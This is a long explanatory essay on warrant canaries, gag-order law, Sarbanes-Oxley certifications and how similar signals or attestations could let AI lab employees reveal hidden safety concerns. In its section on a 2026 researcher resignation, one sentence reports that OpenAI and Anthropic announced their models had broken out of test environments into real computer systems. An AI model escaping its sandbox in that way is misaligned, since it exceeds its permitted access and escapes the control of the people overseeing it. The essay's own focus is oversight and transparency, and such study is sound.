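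A judge might hold both that the government cannot force a company to publish a lie and that the company broke the gag order by letting its canary lapse. The company would then have no lawful way out of a dilemma it had created. This is a good reason to follow EFF's advice to hire a lawyer and ask a court for permission before the next statement is due, rather than let the canary lapse as an act of civil disobedience.

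In 2014, EFF knew of no case upholding a canary, and in 2016 Just Security still described it as an open question whether the government could force a company to keep publishing one. The government probably did not try to force Reddit to do so, since Reddit dropped its statement. Later appeals over gag orders addressed different questions. Recipients often litigate these orders under seal, so a ruling could exist without the public knowing.

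### What courts have decided about gag orders

The early challenges concerned ordinary gags. Nick Merrill, who ran a small internet company, brought the first known challenge in 2004 but could not publicly identify himself as the plaintiff until 2010. In 2006 Congress gave recipients a way to challenge a gag in court, but told judges to treat some official certifications of harm as conclusive unless the official had acted in bad faith.

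In *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (2008), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, decided that the gag was "not a typical" prior restraint, partly because the people it silences, unlike film distributors, do not customarily seek to speak in public. But the court still required more protection for them. It suggested that a recipient should have about ten days to object, after which the government would have 30 days to go to court and the court perhaps 60 days to decide. The government would also have to give a good reason to expect harm, not just an official's assurance. The judges disagreed about whether full strict scrutiny applied, which left room for Wexler's argument that a forced lie should face a harder test than a gag.

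Judge Susan Illston, a federal trial judge in California, went further in 2013 and held that the gags were unconstitutional. Congress changed the law in 2015 through the USA FREEDOM Act, and Illston upheld the new version. Two recipients, the phone company CREDO Mobile and the internet company Cloudflare, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and lost in 2017. The court's amended opinion, *In re National Security Letter* (2022), is now in force.

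The court applied strict scrutiny because the gag restricts speech about a particular subject, but it upheld the law. The FBI must consider each recipient individually and identify one of the four listed harms. If a recipient objects, the government must go to court within 30 days and bear the burden of proof. Cloudflare complained that the gag takes full effect before any judge reviews it, and that the FBI has to reassess it only after three years or when the investigation closes.

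This decision weakened Wexler's argument considerably. In the Ninth Circuit, an ordinary gag now faces strict scrutiny and can survive it, so a company gains little by showing that an order to keep publishing a false canary would face strict scrutiny too. The company would have to persuade the judges that forcing a lie is less justified than forcing silence, perhaps by citing Sack's remark about Galileo.

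Gag orders can also last a long time. In the Ninth Circuit's *Merrick Garland v. Under Seal* (2022), a company had received three letters with indefinite gags and did not ask for a review until 2018. The court upheld the gags. But after the FBI told Twitter that it had lifted the gags on two letters received in 2015 and 2016, the company published the letters in its *Transparency update*. Disclosures like these let outsiders check whether they interpreted a canary's lapse correctly.

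### Reporting in bands

Before 2014, the government classified all information about how many secret demands a company had received. After Edward Snowden leaked documents about US surveillance in 2013, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other companies sued for permission to publish their numbers. They settled in January 2014 for permission to report them in wide ranges, or bands. The next year, Congress put an expanded version of those terms into law as section 1874 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which lets a company choose among four reporting formats.

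| How often the company reports | What it counts | Width of each band |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Letters, FISA orders for content and other FISA orders, with some further breakdown | 1,000 |
| Every six months | The same three categories, without the breakdown | 500 |
| Every six months | All national security demands together | 250 |
| Once a year | All national security demands together | 100 |

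Every band starts at zero. The Ninth Circuit's *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023) gives the example of a company that has received one FISA content order, three other FISA orders and no letters. In the second format, the company would report 0 to 499 in each category. Readers would learn that it had not received thousands of demands, but not whether it had received any letters.

The negotiated reporting bands show the public the rough scale of surveillance without revealing when a company receives its first order. The 2014 settlement also helped keep this secret by making companies wait two years before reporting the first order of its kind for a product or service.

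A company can reveal its first national security order by starting to report a range instead of an exact number. Pinterest had reported "National Security: 0" every quarter since July 2013, then switched in 2015 to half-yearly reports of 0 to 249. EFF thought this strongly implied that Pinterest had received a request, because it could otherwise have kept reporting zero. A range hides the first order much better if the company has used it from the beginning.

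Twitter wanted to publish more than the settlement allowed. In April 2014 it sent the FBI a draft report with exact totals, including any zeros, and with narrower bands that started at one. The FBI refused, though it was willing to let Twitter tell users that surveillance affected "only an infinitesimally small percentage" of them. Twitter sued that October.

Just Security's *US Government Makes Slight Concession in Twitter's Warrant-Canary Suit* reports that, early in the case, the government conceded that a company may announce that it has never received any national security request, provided it owes the government no other duty of secrecy. The government cited rsync.net's canary as an example. But it maintained that once a company has received a request of any type, it may not reveal the type "even by implication", and so may not name the types it has never received. Purism's page tells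 users that the Justice Department has found canaries legal, which overstates the concession, because the government did not agree that a company could remove its statement after receiving a request.

Twitter lost its appeal in the Ninth Circuit in 2023. The judges again applied strict scrutiny and relied heavily on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers could not see. They accepted that detailed numbers could show foreign adversaries which services to avoid and which to use. In a public declaration, an FBI official warned against revealing "whether or when" a company had received a particular type of demand. A lapsed canary reveals that, so the decision would help the government in a canary case, though this was not one. EFF called it a "disappointing, dangerous opinion". The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling.

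### Australia's ban

Australia outlawed the original statement, that no warrant has been received, for certain warrants. A 2015 law on data retention makes it an offence to disclose information about the "existence or non-existence" of a journalist information warrant, which lets an agency search a journalist's phone and internet records to identify a source. A 1995 law probably already banned similar disclosures about interception warrants.

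Under such a rule, an Australian phone company breaks the law by announcing that it has received no warrant of that kind, even if this is true. Since the company can't publish the statement, readers learn nothing from its absence, and the government never has to force anyone to lie. The Open University's *Resisting Access Requests* also warns that the usual legal assumption behind canaries doesn't hold in Australia for several types of warrant. The ban covers only those types, but a broad statement such as "we have received no secret orders" would probably also break the law, because it implies that none of the listed warrants exists.

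A ban like this would be much harder to defend in the US because it would stop companies from making true statements about themselves before the government had given them any secret to keep. The US government's concession in the Twitter case suggests it did not want to defend that position.

### How canaries have worked in practice

The most systematic attempt to monitor canaries was Canary Watch, a website that EFF and four partners, including the Freedom of the Press Foundation, launched in early 2015. It started with 11 canaries, reached 50 within four months and had almost 70 when it closed in May 2016. EFF's closure announcement said that no court or government had ordered it to shut down the site. The partners thought they had made canaries better known and that the wider internet could now monitor them. News of Reddit's missing statement had spread quickly without their help.

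EFF's description of the project suggests that monitoring canaries was very difficult. Some companies published canaries days or weeks late, and others posted one and never updated it. Some canaries moved to new addresses, changed slightly in wording, or disappeared and came back unchanged. Others vanished along with the whole website. Formats ranged from plain text to images, and schedules from daily to yearly, which made automatic checking difficult. EFF reported "numerous false alarms" but did not count them or compare them with confirmed orders, so the project gives no measure of how often a lapsed canary means that a company has received a secret order.

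Apple's canary illustrates the problem. In November 2013 the company said it had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In September 2014 observers noticed that the sentence was missing from Apple's recent reports, and some inferred that Apple had received an order. Wexler thought this was probably a false alarm, because Apple had changed the format of its reports.

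SpiderOak's canary disappeared in August 2018. The company said the canary had only changed, not died. Schneier replied in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died* (2018) that a change is equivalent to a death, because "that's how they work". He concluded that SpiderOak had either received a secret demand it had to hide or misunderstood its own canary. The first explanation may be right, but the false alarms at Canary Watch make the second quite plausible. SpiderOak's denial gave readers very little information, because a company under a gag order could hardly have offered a more candid explanation.

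A neglected warrant canary can look the same as one stopped by a gag order. SoftIron, a computer hardware company, promises a new statement every quarter in its *Warrant Canary* (2024), but the latest one listed dates from December 2024. That might mean the company has received a secret subpoena, or only that the person who updated the page has left.

Some lapses have been genuine. The email collective Riseup let its canary expire in 2016 because of sealed warrants. It later published a new canary without the claim that it was under no gag orders. In 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency network, removed its canary and wrote in the public record of changes to its website that a state authority had made a confidential enquiry. Riseup's case shows that a canary may work only once. A company that has received one order can't truthfully say again that it has never received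 any, and under the band rules a US company subject to a gag can't report zero for a later period either.

Even a correct inference gives users little to act on. Schneier pointed out that a national security letter could affect one Reddit user or millions, and that outsiders could not tell which, or whether Reddit was fighting it. Just Security agreed that users had little reason to leave the site, but thought the episode was worthwhile because it made people ask questions about secret surveillance. A canary can prompt such questions from the public, but an overseer who wanted to investigate would still need another way to learn the details.

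### Signals by conduct

A company can also reveal a secret order through its actions. In August 2013 Ladar Levison shut down Lavabit, the encrypted email service that Snowden had used. The government had demanded customer records and forbidden Levison to talk about it. He posted a message saying that he had expected the First Amendment to let him speak out, but that Congress had passed laws to the contrary. Reporters quickly inferred he had received a secret order, although they couldn't tell whether it was a national security letter or some kind of warrant. According to Wexler, Levison was held in contempt of court for delaying compliance with the orders, which does not settle whether closing the service and posting the message broke the gag.

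Levison's closure of Lavabit was a more convincing signal than most lapsed canaries, because few owners would close a working business by mistake or to attract attention. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement was credible for a similar reason. But such signals are rare because they require a sacrifice, and Lavabit's closure also left its customers without their email service.

Wexler expected companies to find cheaper methods by building the signal into their technology, which she called "disclosure by design". For example, an email provider could install a tripwire that notifies users whenever anyone opens their data, including when the provider complies with a secret order. The provider could disconnect the tripwire before complying, but a user could guard against that by hiring an outside service to request the data regularly and check that the alert still worked. If the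 alert failed, the user could infer that the provider had complied with an order.

To prevent this, the government would have to ban the tripwire before sending the company any order. Wexler argued that such a ban would face strict scrutiny. Courts give the government more freedom to regulate conduct when its reasons are unrelated to suppressing a message, but this ban would target the technology because of the message it conveys to users. She acknowledged that users would still have to trust the company running the system, as they do with a written canary. The sceptics' objection also applies, since a company that installs an alarm to expose secret orders has planned the disclosure at least as deliberately as one that stops posting a statement.

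## Canaries and other public signals from lab employees

The main legal argument for canaries is that the Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech. This argument usually does not help a lab employee, because she is bound by a contract with her employer rather than a gag order. The constitutional limit does not apply to private companies, and courts will usually treat an employee's promise to speak or stay silent like any other contract term.

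### When the employer writes the rules

A company could use its contracts to block a canary in two ways. It could forbid staff to say whether any safety problem exists, so that even a truthful first post would be a breach, as under Australia's ban. Or it could require an employee to publish a routine reassurance every month, so that stopping would breach her contract.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, is the best-known attempt to adapt canaries to an AI company. One commenter, who was not a lawyer, was unsure whether a company could enforce a promise to publish a known falsehood. The commenter thought the canary would work anyway, because it was hard to imagine OpenAI suing someone for "not proactively lying".

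That reply is fairly strong. To win, the company would have to tell a court which statement the employee owed it and how her refusal caused harm. If the statement was false, the company would be asking for damages because she would not mislead the public. The lawsuit would also attract far more attention than a missing post. In the same discussion, former OpenAI employees Beth Barnes and Jacob Hilton similarly argued that suing over reasonable safety criticism would have hurt OpenAI itself.

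The threat of bad publicity is weaker if the contract sends disputes to private arbitration, as OpenAI's exit agreements did. It also does little to protect current staff, whom the company can dismiss without suing. The reader who proposed the argument warned that it might stop working if companies wrote future agreements with canaries in mind. The simplest way to do that would be to ban the first post. The company could then object to it as an unauthorised statement about its internal affairs, and would never have to demand that an employee lie.

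### The list of former OpenAI staff

The LessWrong post appeared soon after the news about OpenAI's exit agreements. The agreements were secret, so outsiders could easily have taken a former employee's silence to mean that she had no criticism. The organisers compiled an incomplete list of the more than 500 former staff who might have signed. They invited anyone not bound by the terms to say so in a comment or an email, and promised to update that person's entry.

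They were most worried about former employees who had moved into AI policy or safety testing, including the head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute and the chief technology officer of its British counterpart. They thought the public could hardly trust someone to evaluate OpenAI while a contract forbade that person to criticise it. Hilton thought they had exaggerated the effect on such jobs, because officials have their own reasons to avoid disparaging particular companies and the agreement did not forbid every act that might lower OpenAI's value. He still thought it was highly inappropriate for OpenAI to issue these agreements so widely.

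Some people replied, and the organisers removed four of them from their list of people in policy and testing roles. Three said they had never signed, and the fourth, Barnes, said OpenAI had recently released her. According to the post, five people had publicly reported being released. According to a note to it, seven people had said the terms did not bind them, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, and Evan Hubinger, who later led alignment science at Anthropic.

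This was a canary only in a loose sense, because nobody had published a regular statement that could disappear. It relied on people who were free to speak saying so, which would make everyone else's silence more suspicious. Suppose that 100 people have left a company and that an agreement still binds 50 of them. If 45 of the 50 free people say they are free, 55 people stay silent and 91% of those are bound. If only five speak up, 95 people stay silent and 53% of those are bound, barely more than the 50% an outsider would have assumed without any replies.

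OpenAI's former staff were much closer to the second case. Hilton suggested that people whom OpenAI had released might still say nothing because they feared retaliation, wanted time to choose their words, disliked public controversy or had no wish to criticise their old employer. One former employee had another reason to stay silent, because OpenAI's email lifted the non-disparagement clause but not the promise to keep the agreement secret. Even saying "OpenAI has released me" seemed to be a breach. The employee asked for permission to mention the agreement, and OpenAI gave it. Other people received broader emails, which said that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement at all.

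Kelsey Piper, who had broken the original story, gave better evidence in the discussion. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the releases, and all later told her that OpenAI had released them. Many others had since confirmed the same. People who signed before 2019 did not always get an email, but those she knew of could get a release by asking. She said the overwhelming majority of the email's recipients made no immediate public comment.

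The organisers objected that anyone still bound could not say so. Piper answered that she would probably have heard from such people anonymously. Her first half-dozen contacts are useful evidence because she found them before anyone knew whom OpenAI would release. If OpenAI had left out half of its former staff, the chance that six people picked at random would all have been released would be under 2%. If it had left out a tenth, the chance would be 53%. Her contacts were not a random sample, but she still learned more from a few private conversations than the organisers could learn from the silence of hundreds of people. Those conversations make it unlikely that OpenAI released only a few people, though it could still have kept some important ones bound.

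### How much a lapse reveals

A planned canary could do better, because each signer would have a record of earlier statements. How much a lapse should worry an outsider depends on three numbers: how likely a serious hidden concern was beforehand, how often the canary lapses when there is one, and how often it lapses by accident. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines them:

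P(concern | lapse) = P(lapse | concern) × P(concern) ÷ [P(lapse | concern) × P(concern) + P(lapse | no concern) × P(no concern)]

This example uses invented numbers. An engineer publishes a canary every month. In any month, there is a 5% chance that she knows of a serious hidden concern. If she does, there is a 90% chance that she lets the canary lapse. If she doesn't, there is still a 10% chance that it lapses because she forgets, falls ill or loses her password.

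Over 1,000 such months, she has a concern in 50 and lets the canary lapse in 45 of them. In the other 950 months, it lapses by accident 95 times. An outsider sees 140 lapses, of which 45, or about 32%, are real warnings. If she reduces accidental lapses to 2% of those 950 months, false alarms fall from 95 to 19, and about 70% of lapses are real warnings.

| Accidental lapse rate | Real warnings in 1,000 months | False alarms in 1,000 months | Chance of a concern after a lapse | Chance of a concern after a renewal |
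|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 45 | 19 | 70% | 0.5% |

Careless upkeep makes a lapse much weaker evidence of a hidden concern in this example because concerns are rare, so false alarms can happen in far more months than real ones. If concerns were rarer still, at 1%, a lapse in even the carefully maintained canary would indicate only a 31% chance of a hidden concern. Nobody has measured these rates for lab employees, and Canary Watch did not measure them for companies.

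A company with nothing to hide might allow a canary so that its customers and regulators can see the apparent risk fall. As the last column shows, each renewal lowers that risk from 5% to about half a percent.

### Designing a staff canary

Most of the design rules are meant to reduce accidental lapses without discouraging real ones. The wording should stay the same every time, so that readers don't have to guess whether an edit means anything, as they did with SpiderOak's canary. It should also describe a particular kind of event, because "I know of no failed safety test that my company has hidden from its board" is much easier to interpret than "I have no concerns".

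Barnes liked a related idea, which she credited to Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. A company would publish specific "underlined statements", and employees could anonymously attach public caveats or contradictions. She thought this would suit promises to pause development at a certain level of capability. The company would choose the wording of the statements. Employees would have to write something to object, so forgetting a deadline would not raise an alarm.

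Fixed dates matter because without a deadline, readers can't be sure that a canary is late. A reminder and a few days' grace would prevent many accidental lapses, but they would also give a manager time to pressure an employee who had decided to stop posting the statement.

Having several signers can make a lapse stronger evidence of a hidden concern. Suppose two engineers see the same test results and each has the 10% accidental lapse rate. If their accidents are unrelated, both will forget in the same month only 1% of the time, and the chance of a hidden concern is 81% when both lapse, compared with 32% when a lone signer does. But if they missed the deadline because the whole team was at a conference, the second lapse adds no evidence.

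A larger group also produces more accidental lapses. If each of 50 signers has a 2% chance of lapsing by accident in a given month, at least one will do so in 64% of months. Five or more would lapse by accident in only about 0.3% of months, so an outsider could wait for five lapses before worrying. But if only three of the 50 had seen the bad result, their lapses alone would not reach that threshold. It is probably better to recruit signers from the few teams that would see a serious failure than to collect as many names as possible.

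An independent monitor could keep the list of signers, send the reminders and publish the number who renewed. It could also record in advance who was going on leave or changing jobs. It should not ask for explanations after a lapse, because a signer with an innocent excuse would give it and one with a real concern would have to lie or refuse to answer.

These rules create a legal problem because a more informative canary is harder to defend in court. The safest solution is still for the company to approve the canary in writing, including each signer's right to stop signing without giving a reason. The canary then depends on the goodwill of the company it is meant to check, at least until a law requires something similar.

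### How people could game it

A company that disliked its canary could keep most employees from signing. Managers might hint that signing was disloyal, or lawyers might advise against it. If most staff refuse from the start, their missing signatures reflect this pressure more than any danger. The monitor should therefore count only people who signed last time and have now stopped. Even then, if 30 people stopped on the same day, outsiders could not easily tell whether they had all seen an alarming result or had joined a protest.

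Vague wording would let a company keep a meaningless canary. Staff could keep signing "I know of no safety issue that the company is not handling appropriately" through almost any crisis, because they could tell themselves that somebody was handling it.

Pressure to renew is harder to detect. Suppose the manager of the careful engineer with a 2% accidental rate makes it clear that a lapse would end her career, and she now lets the canary lapse in only 30% of the months when she has a concern. A lapse then implies a 44% chance of a concern instead of 70%, and a renewal leaves a 3.6% chance, about seven times as high as before. Readers who did not know about the pressure would feel much safer after a renewal than they should. Unlike an informal canary, a signed attestation with legal penalties for lying would give her a reason to resist the pressure.

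Employees could abuse the canary too, for example by threatening to stop signing unless their team got more pay or computing power. Suppose signers let the canary lapse over such disputes in 8% of the months when they had no safety concern, in addition to the 2% when it lapsed by accident. The chance that they had a concern when the canary lapsed would again be only 32%. If the company gave in to a threat, the canary would continue and outsiders would not learn of the bargain. A threat over a real hazard might get the hazard fixed, but the public would not hear about that either.

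The worst risk for an honest signer is being the only one who stops signing. If nine people saw a test result and eight renew their statements, everyone at the company knows who objected. Publishing the number of signers instead of their names would hide her identity from the public, but managers could still ask each of the nine whether they had signed.

The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 suggests how that might feel. Huo reported that Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, said the company told him it was because of the way he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. The three warned that the firings were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. OpenAI said that each had broken its rules more than once and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Colleagues could not easily check either account,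 and an engineer deciding whether to let her canary lapse alone might well believe the more worrying one.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Most public signals from lab employees have been less planned than a canary. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving AI. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders said he agreed and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

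Coxon had given up his unvested Anthropic shares to send this message, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might have given him a reason to attack Anthropic, but he criticised OpenAI just as publicly.

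Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported him, which made his view harder to dismiss as one person's alarm. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted Hubinger's estimate that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making an AI far more capable than people do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

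None of this told outsiders about a particular hidden failure. Coxon said in his interview with Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that the race would force it to cut corners later. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) pointed out that Coxon had not called the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure on it. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) urged members of Congress to pay attention, but described the warnings as "impossible to validate or appraise".

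If Coxon had signed a monthly canary about concealed test failures, he could apparently have renewed it until the day he left. A specifically worded canary and a public resignation can therefore give different signals about the same company, and both can be honest. Hubinger could never honestly have signed a canary saying "I have no serious concerns about AI safety", so his missing signature would have revealed nothing new in any month.

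The huge reaction also did not reflect how much new information Coxon had provided. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, found that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe, and thought his posts had spread because of their timing. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The announcements gave regulators specific events to investigate, and Coxon's posts gave them a reason to do so quickly.

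### The pacing letter

Six weeks earlier, a much larger group of employees had sent a milder signal. On 28 July 2026, staff at several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then exceed people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

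An early version of the page listed 1,171 signatories, and the total passed 1,300 by September. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the page as a request for Washington's help in case a slowdown became necessary.

The blogger thezvi reproduced a rough count of signatures by company in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The count used staff numbers from LinkedIn.

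| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The letter gave outsiders good evidence that leaders of several competing companies, and not just a few dissidents, were worried about the pace of AI research, even though those leaders had commercial reasons to sound confident. Signing alongside them also protected junior staff, since a manager would find it hard to punish someone for agreeing with the chief executive.

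But that protection makes the differences between companies hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so signing took little courage there, and some employees may have signed to please their managers. The higher share at Anthropic might reflect more worry, more encouragement or better organising. Thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing, which could mean that its staff disagreed, were afraid to sign or were never invited. Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees did not sign, so readers can infer almost nothing from one person's missing name, as with the list of former OpenAI staff.

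The wording was also deliberately broad. Thezvi thought the letter said about as much as it could without losing important signatories, and praised its use of "pacing" instead of "pause" or "slowdown". Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, was glad the letter existed but called it far from "real candor". He objected, for example, that "emerging risks" could mean that summer's security incidents or the end of humanity. Someone worried about either could sign, so a signature did not show which danger the signer had in mind.

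Readers of thezvi's post disagreed about whether such a letter could change policy. One thought that open letters work when employees use them to pressure their own managers, as OpenAI's staff did to demand Sam Altman's return, but doubted that this one would move the US government. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said such letters are very useful because officials know they lack expertise, and a credible public signal helps them justify acting. An official who wanted to know what the signatories had seen inside their companies would still have had to ask them, and the letter did not release them from their confidentiality duties.

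## Periodic attestations

An official who wants to know what the signatories of such a letter have seen could require periodic attestations, which are signed answers to set questions on set dates. Unlike a canary, an attestation is required by a regulator, a board or someone else with authority over the signer. A false attestation carries a penalty, which gives the signer a reason to resist a manager who wants a reassuring answer. If she refuses to sign, whoever required the attestation will know and can ask her why.

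False alarms are much easier to resolve with attestations than with canaries. Outsiders can only guess why a canary has lapsed, but the reader of an attestation can telephone the signer and, if she was ill, find that out within minutes. A law that requires attestations can also allow her to answer without breaking her confidentiality duty. If the company adopts them voluntarily, it can give her that permission in writing.

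### What executives certify

US securities law has the best-known system of this kind. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 makes the chief executive and finance chief of every company that files regular reports with the SEC sign a statement with each quarterly and annual report. Under the rules in the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), each of them certified that:

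- They had reviewed the report, and to their knowledge it contained no untrue or misleading statement about anything material, meaning important to investors.
- To their knowledge, the accounts fairly presented the company's finances.
- They were responsible for procedures that bring material information to their attention, and had recently evaluated how well those procedures worked.
- They had told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant flaws in the company's financial controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls.

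Executives who certify that they set up procedures for reporting problems to them will find it harder to claim that nobody told them about one. The SEC meant these procedures to cover all material information, not only financial figures. If an AI company files these reports, its executives may therefore have to consider whether a safety failure matters to investors. But they could leave out a danger to the public that posed no material risk to the business.

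Companies may not change the certification's wording, even if a change seems trivial. This rule stops their lawyers from softening it, and it means readers never have to wonder, as SpiderOak's users did, whether a new phrase is a signal.

Section 906 of the Act adds criminal penalties. It requires the same two executives to state in writing that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. Under the U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021), an executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the executive does so "willfully", the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years. The statute does not define the difference between knowing and willful certification.

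### Passing the question down

The chief executive of a large company cannot check every figure personally. In a practice called sub-certification, junior managers sign internal statements about their own part of the business, and the chief executive and finance chief rely on these when signing their own. Compliance Week notes that the Act does not require sub-certification, but that many companies use it, partly to let their executives "breathe a little easier".

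Sub-certification puts the question to people who are more likely to know the answer. A regional sales manager knows whether her team recorded a sale before the customer agreed to it, but the chief executive probably does not. However, sub-certification can leave nobody feeling responsible. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* warns that responsibility may shift to someone else or become unclear, and that junior signatures do not replace the executives' own diligence. Lawyers read an SEC enforcement action in 2004 as a warning that a chief executive must do more than get a bare assurance from a senior colleague.

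A superior's signature may also discourage subordinates from reporting fraud. Lowe, Pope and Samuels (2015) suggested that an employee who knows that her superior committed fraud, and then sees him certify that there was none, will feel less personal responsibility to report it, perhaps because she thinks he has taken on that responsibility. If they are right, a lab should give each person who saw the test result her own form rather than let a team leader answer for the whole team.

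### Did certification change anything?

Sarbanes-Oxley certification made companies disclose more. Between August 2002 and November 2004, at least 261 companies disclosed, in response to section 302, a material weakness (a serious flaw) in the internal controls meant to catch accounting errors. Many of these flaws might otherwise have stayed private. We can't tell from this count how many weaknesses companies kept hidden, or whether the disclosures prevented any fraud.

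Investors seem to have learned little from the signatures. A month before the Act, the SEC had ordered 947 large companies to have their top executives certify recent accounts. Of the 695 companies with a deadline of 14 August 2002, 631 filed on time and 64 did not, though many of those 64 had an extension. By the end of the next day, only 334 certifications had clearly met the SEC's requirements. According to Florida State University (2007), the finance researchers Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that certification did not sway investors. Haslem said this was because the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

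Their result is weaker evidence against attestations for AI labs than it looks. Analysts had followed these companies for years and could read their published accounts, while outsiders know very little about a lab's unreleased models. The study also measured how investors responded to certification, not whether executives became more careful because they had to sign.

Evidence on reporting quality is more encouraging but hard to interpret. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies of the Act. Financial reporting seemed to have improved since 2002, but the studies gave only weak evidence that the Act was the cause. The Act made many changes at once, such as creating a regulator for auditors and making boards' audit committees more independent. It also applied to most public companies, which left few comparable companies exempt.

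Section 404 of the Act requires an outside review of a company's internal controls, but companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares did not have to comply, so the two groups could be compared. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore (2022), in *The Certification Effect of New Legislation*, used this threshold to study what happened after companies admitted errors in their accounts. They had complete data on 752 such restatements, announced by 410 companies between 1997 and 2006, and recorded whether each company replaced its chief executive within a year.

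After the Act, exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace the chief executive following a restatement, while companies under the full rules became 26% less likely to do so. The change did not extend to finance chiefs, who are more directly responsible for the accounts. Pozner and her colleagues concluded that complying with a strict law had made companies look respectable, so they felt less pressure to act when something went wrong. Exempt companies needed another way to show they were serious, and dismissing the chief executive was very visible.

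The exemption covered the outside review, but executives on both sides of the threshold still had to sign under section 302. The study therefore does not measure the effect of signing. It does suggest a risk for labs, where a board with a full set of signed safety forms might treat them as a reason not to investigate further.

False certification has rarely led to punishment on its own. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried on the new criminal charge. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy on every count in 2005. *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, an article in The New York Sun, reports litigators' view that the charge would probably have added just one more guilty count in cases that had ended in conviction, such as that of WorldCom's Bernard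 Ebbers. A prosecutor who can prove that an executive knew the accounts were false can usually prove ordinary fraud as well.

The SEC can bring civil cases more easily, because its certification rule covers carelessness as well as deliberate lies, but it seldom does. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025) counted fewer than two dozen such actions against chief executives and finance chiefs from 2020 to 2024, though the SEC filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 fiscal year alone. In more than 20 years, the SEC had apparently brought only one case based solely on a knowingly false certification, and none based solely on a careless one. The full article of the same name (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) describes enforcement against executives of S&P 500 companies as "nearly nonexistent".

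Penalties that deterred perfectly would also produce no cases, so these figures do not prove that the penalties fail to deter. But fraud cases have continued, and the SEC usually adds the certification charge to them rather than bringing it alone. Executives at the largest companies have little reason to expect a penalty for careless signing. For a lab attestation, a modest fine that the regulator regularly imposes would probably deter more than a 20-year maximum sentence that is almost never imposed.

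### Statements on the way out

Securities law also requires some statements outside the regular schedule, when an auditor discovers wrongdoing or when an auditor or director leaves. These cover a gap in a quarterly system, because someone who has left will not sign the next form.

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, requires an auditor who finds signs of an illegal act to first tell management and make sure that the audit committee knows. If the act materially affects the accounts, senior management does not correct it, and that failure is serious enough to justify a qualified audit report or the auditor's resignation, the auditor must report to the full board. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor does not receive the copy in that time, it must give the SEC its own report within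 one more business day, even if it resigns.

This procedure gives the company a chance to correct the problem and report itself, but the board cannot stop the report by doing nothing. The law also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what the report says. Such reports are rare, however. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted about 30 in roughly the first seven years. The conditions are demanding, and the company that the auditor would be reporting pays the auditor's fees.

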